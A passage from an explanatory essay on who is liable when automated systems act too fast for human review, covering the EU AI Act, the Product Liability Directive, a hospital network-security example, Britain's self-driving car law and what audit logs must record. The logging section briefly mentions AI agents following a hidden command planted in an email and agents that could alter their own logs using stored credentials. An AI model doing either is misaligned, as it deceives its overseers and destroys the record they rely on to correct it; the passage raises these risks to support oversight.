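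These duties probably wouldn't apply to the hospital's software. The Act doesn't list hospital network security as a high-risk use, and under its preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure. The Act also excludes military systems, so it leaves out two of the fields where machines have to act fastest. Another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires the management of many hospitals to approve their cybersecurity measures and lets countries hold managers liable for breaches of the rules. The managers' role is fairly close to that of Ghanem's accountable owner.

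### Defective products and badly set limits

Fines under the AI Act wouldn't compensate the patient, but a claim under the EU's new Product Liability Directive might. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless.

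The directive also rules out the lift maker's excuse. When courts judge whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning after its sale. According to the preamble, a maker who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The patient could therefore claim the €200,000 from the software company if the software was defective. The hospital would have to rely on its contract to recover its own €50,000, because only individuals can claim under the directive.

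A badly set limit is a different kind of error. Suppose the hospital configured the software to disconnect any server that sends out 50 GB in a night, although the hospital's backups were 80 GB. The software worked as configured, so the patient's better claim is that the hospital was careless.

| | Fault in setting limits | Defective product |
|---|---|---|
| Usual defendant | The organisation that chose the limits | The maker |
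| What the victim must show | Carelessness, harm and a link between them | A defect, harm and a link between them |
| Most useful evidence | What the person who set the limit knew, and any warnings | How the product behaved, compared with the safety people could expect |
| Main defence | The limit was reasonable at the time | The product wasn't defective |

One test of carelessness, the Hand formula from American law, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Not taking the precaution is careless if

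cost of precaution < reduction in probability × loss

Suppose checking the threshold against the backup schedule costs €2,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of this accident from 4% to 1%. With a total loss of €250,000, the check prevents an average of €7,500 of harm a year, so the hospital should have done it. European courts don't necessarily weigh cost against expected harm this way, and rules on fault differ between countries. The European Commission proposed a directive to make fault claims involving AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025. Regulators can also punish poor limits directly, as the SEC did when it fined Knight Capital over its controls.

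The two kinds of liability overlap if the maker supplied 50 GB as the default and the hospital never changed it. Under the directive, the hospital's contribution to the harm doesn't reduce what the maker owes the patient, but the maker may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital afterwards. The maker therefore has a reason to choose safe defaults and to ask customers about their backups during installation.

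Sometimes neither claim succeeds. The threshold may have been reasonable and the software sound, and the accident may have resulted from a combination of events that nobody could have expected. Matthias points out that societies already spread the cost of such accidents through insurance and taxes. If no such scheme covers the patient, they bear the loss.

### Self-driving cars in Great Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires each authorised self-driving car to have a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, that is responsible for how the car drives itself. The person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, can't be prosecuted for how the car drives while the system is in control. If the car runs a red light, for example, regulators deal with the company. The user still has other duties, such as having insurance.

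This immunity is almost the reverse of Elish's crumple zone, but it applies only to authorised features, so it wouldn't protect the operator of a test car like Uber's. The user also becomes responsible again once the car asks them to take over and the allotted time runs out. How fair that is depends on the time allowed, because some drivers respond far more slowly than average.

Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to prove a software defect or find out who set a threshold. The hospital patient would have been much better off under a similar rule. In June 2025, the government said it would bring the 2024 Act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

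### What the logs must show

If nobody was watching, the log is the main evidence of what happened. It needs to record what the machine detected, which version of the software and rules was running, what the machine did, and when the action took effect. It should also include actions that a monitor blocked, because a run of blocked attempts can reveal a fault before it does any harm. For an AI agent, the log has to contain the instructions and documents the model read, since without them nobody can tell whether the model made a bad judgement or followed a hidden command in an email.

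The systems that contribute to the log need synchronized clocks. If the hospital's firewall clock runs three seconds behind the server's, the log will show the disconnection before the transfer that triggered it. EU rules require high-frequency trading firms to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of standard time for this reason. The log must also be stored where the acting system can't alter it, which matters most for agents that can find and use stored credentials.

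Even a perfect log of the action leaves out the most important decision, which is where to set the limit. It may show that the server went offline because 80 GB had left it and the limit was 50 GB, but not why somebody chose 50. Two hospitals could have identical logs even though different people were at fault. In one, the security chief might have ignored a written warning about the size of the backups, while in the other, the backup team might have changed its schedule that afternoon without telling anyone.

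Rosenbacke and colleagues want people to record decisions and objections before acting, and they include the standing instructions that AI agents carry out. The record would also name who decided and state whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision. When an action must happen within two seconds, a person can consider only the instruction beforehand, so the record may be written months before an accident. Ghanem would also record who made each change that widens a machine's limits.

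Such a record is useful only if staff keep it honestly. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that staff may log an objection only after the decision, in which case the record shows that someone heard the objection but not that it could have changed anything. They also distinguish answerability, which means explaining a decision, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to a correction or a penalty. A hospital that records who set every limit but never changes a bad one has answerability but not accountability.

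The records also have to be kept long enough to cover later lawsuits. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, up to a limit of ten years after the product came onto the market. A hospital that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's minimum, may have no evidence left that the limit was reasonable. If a maker refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence it holds, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.
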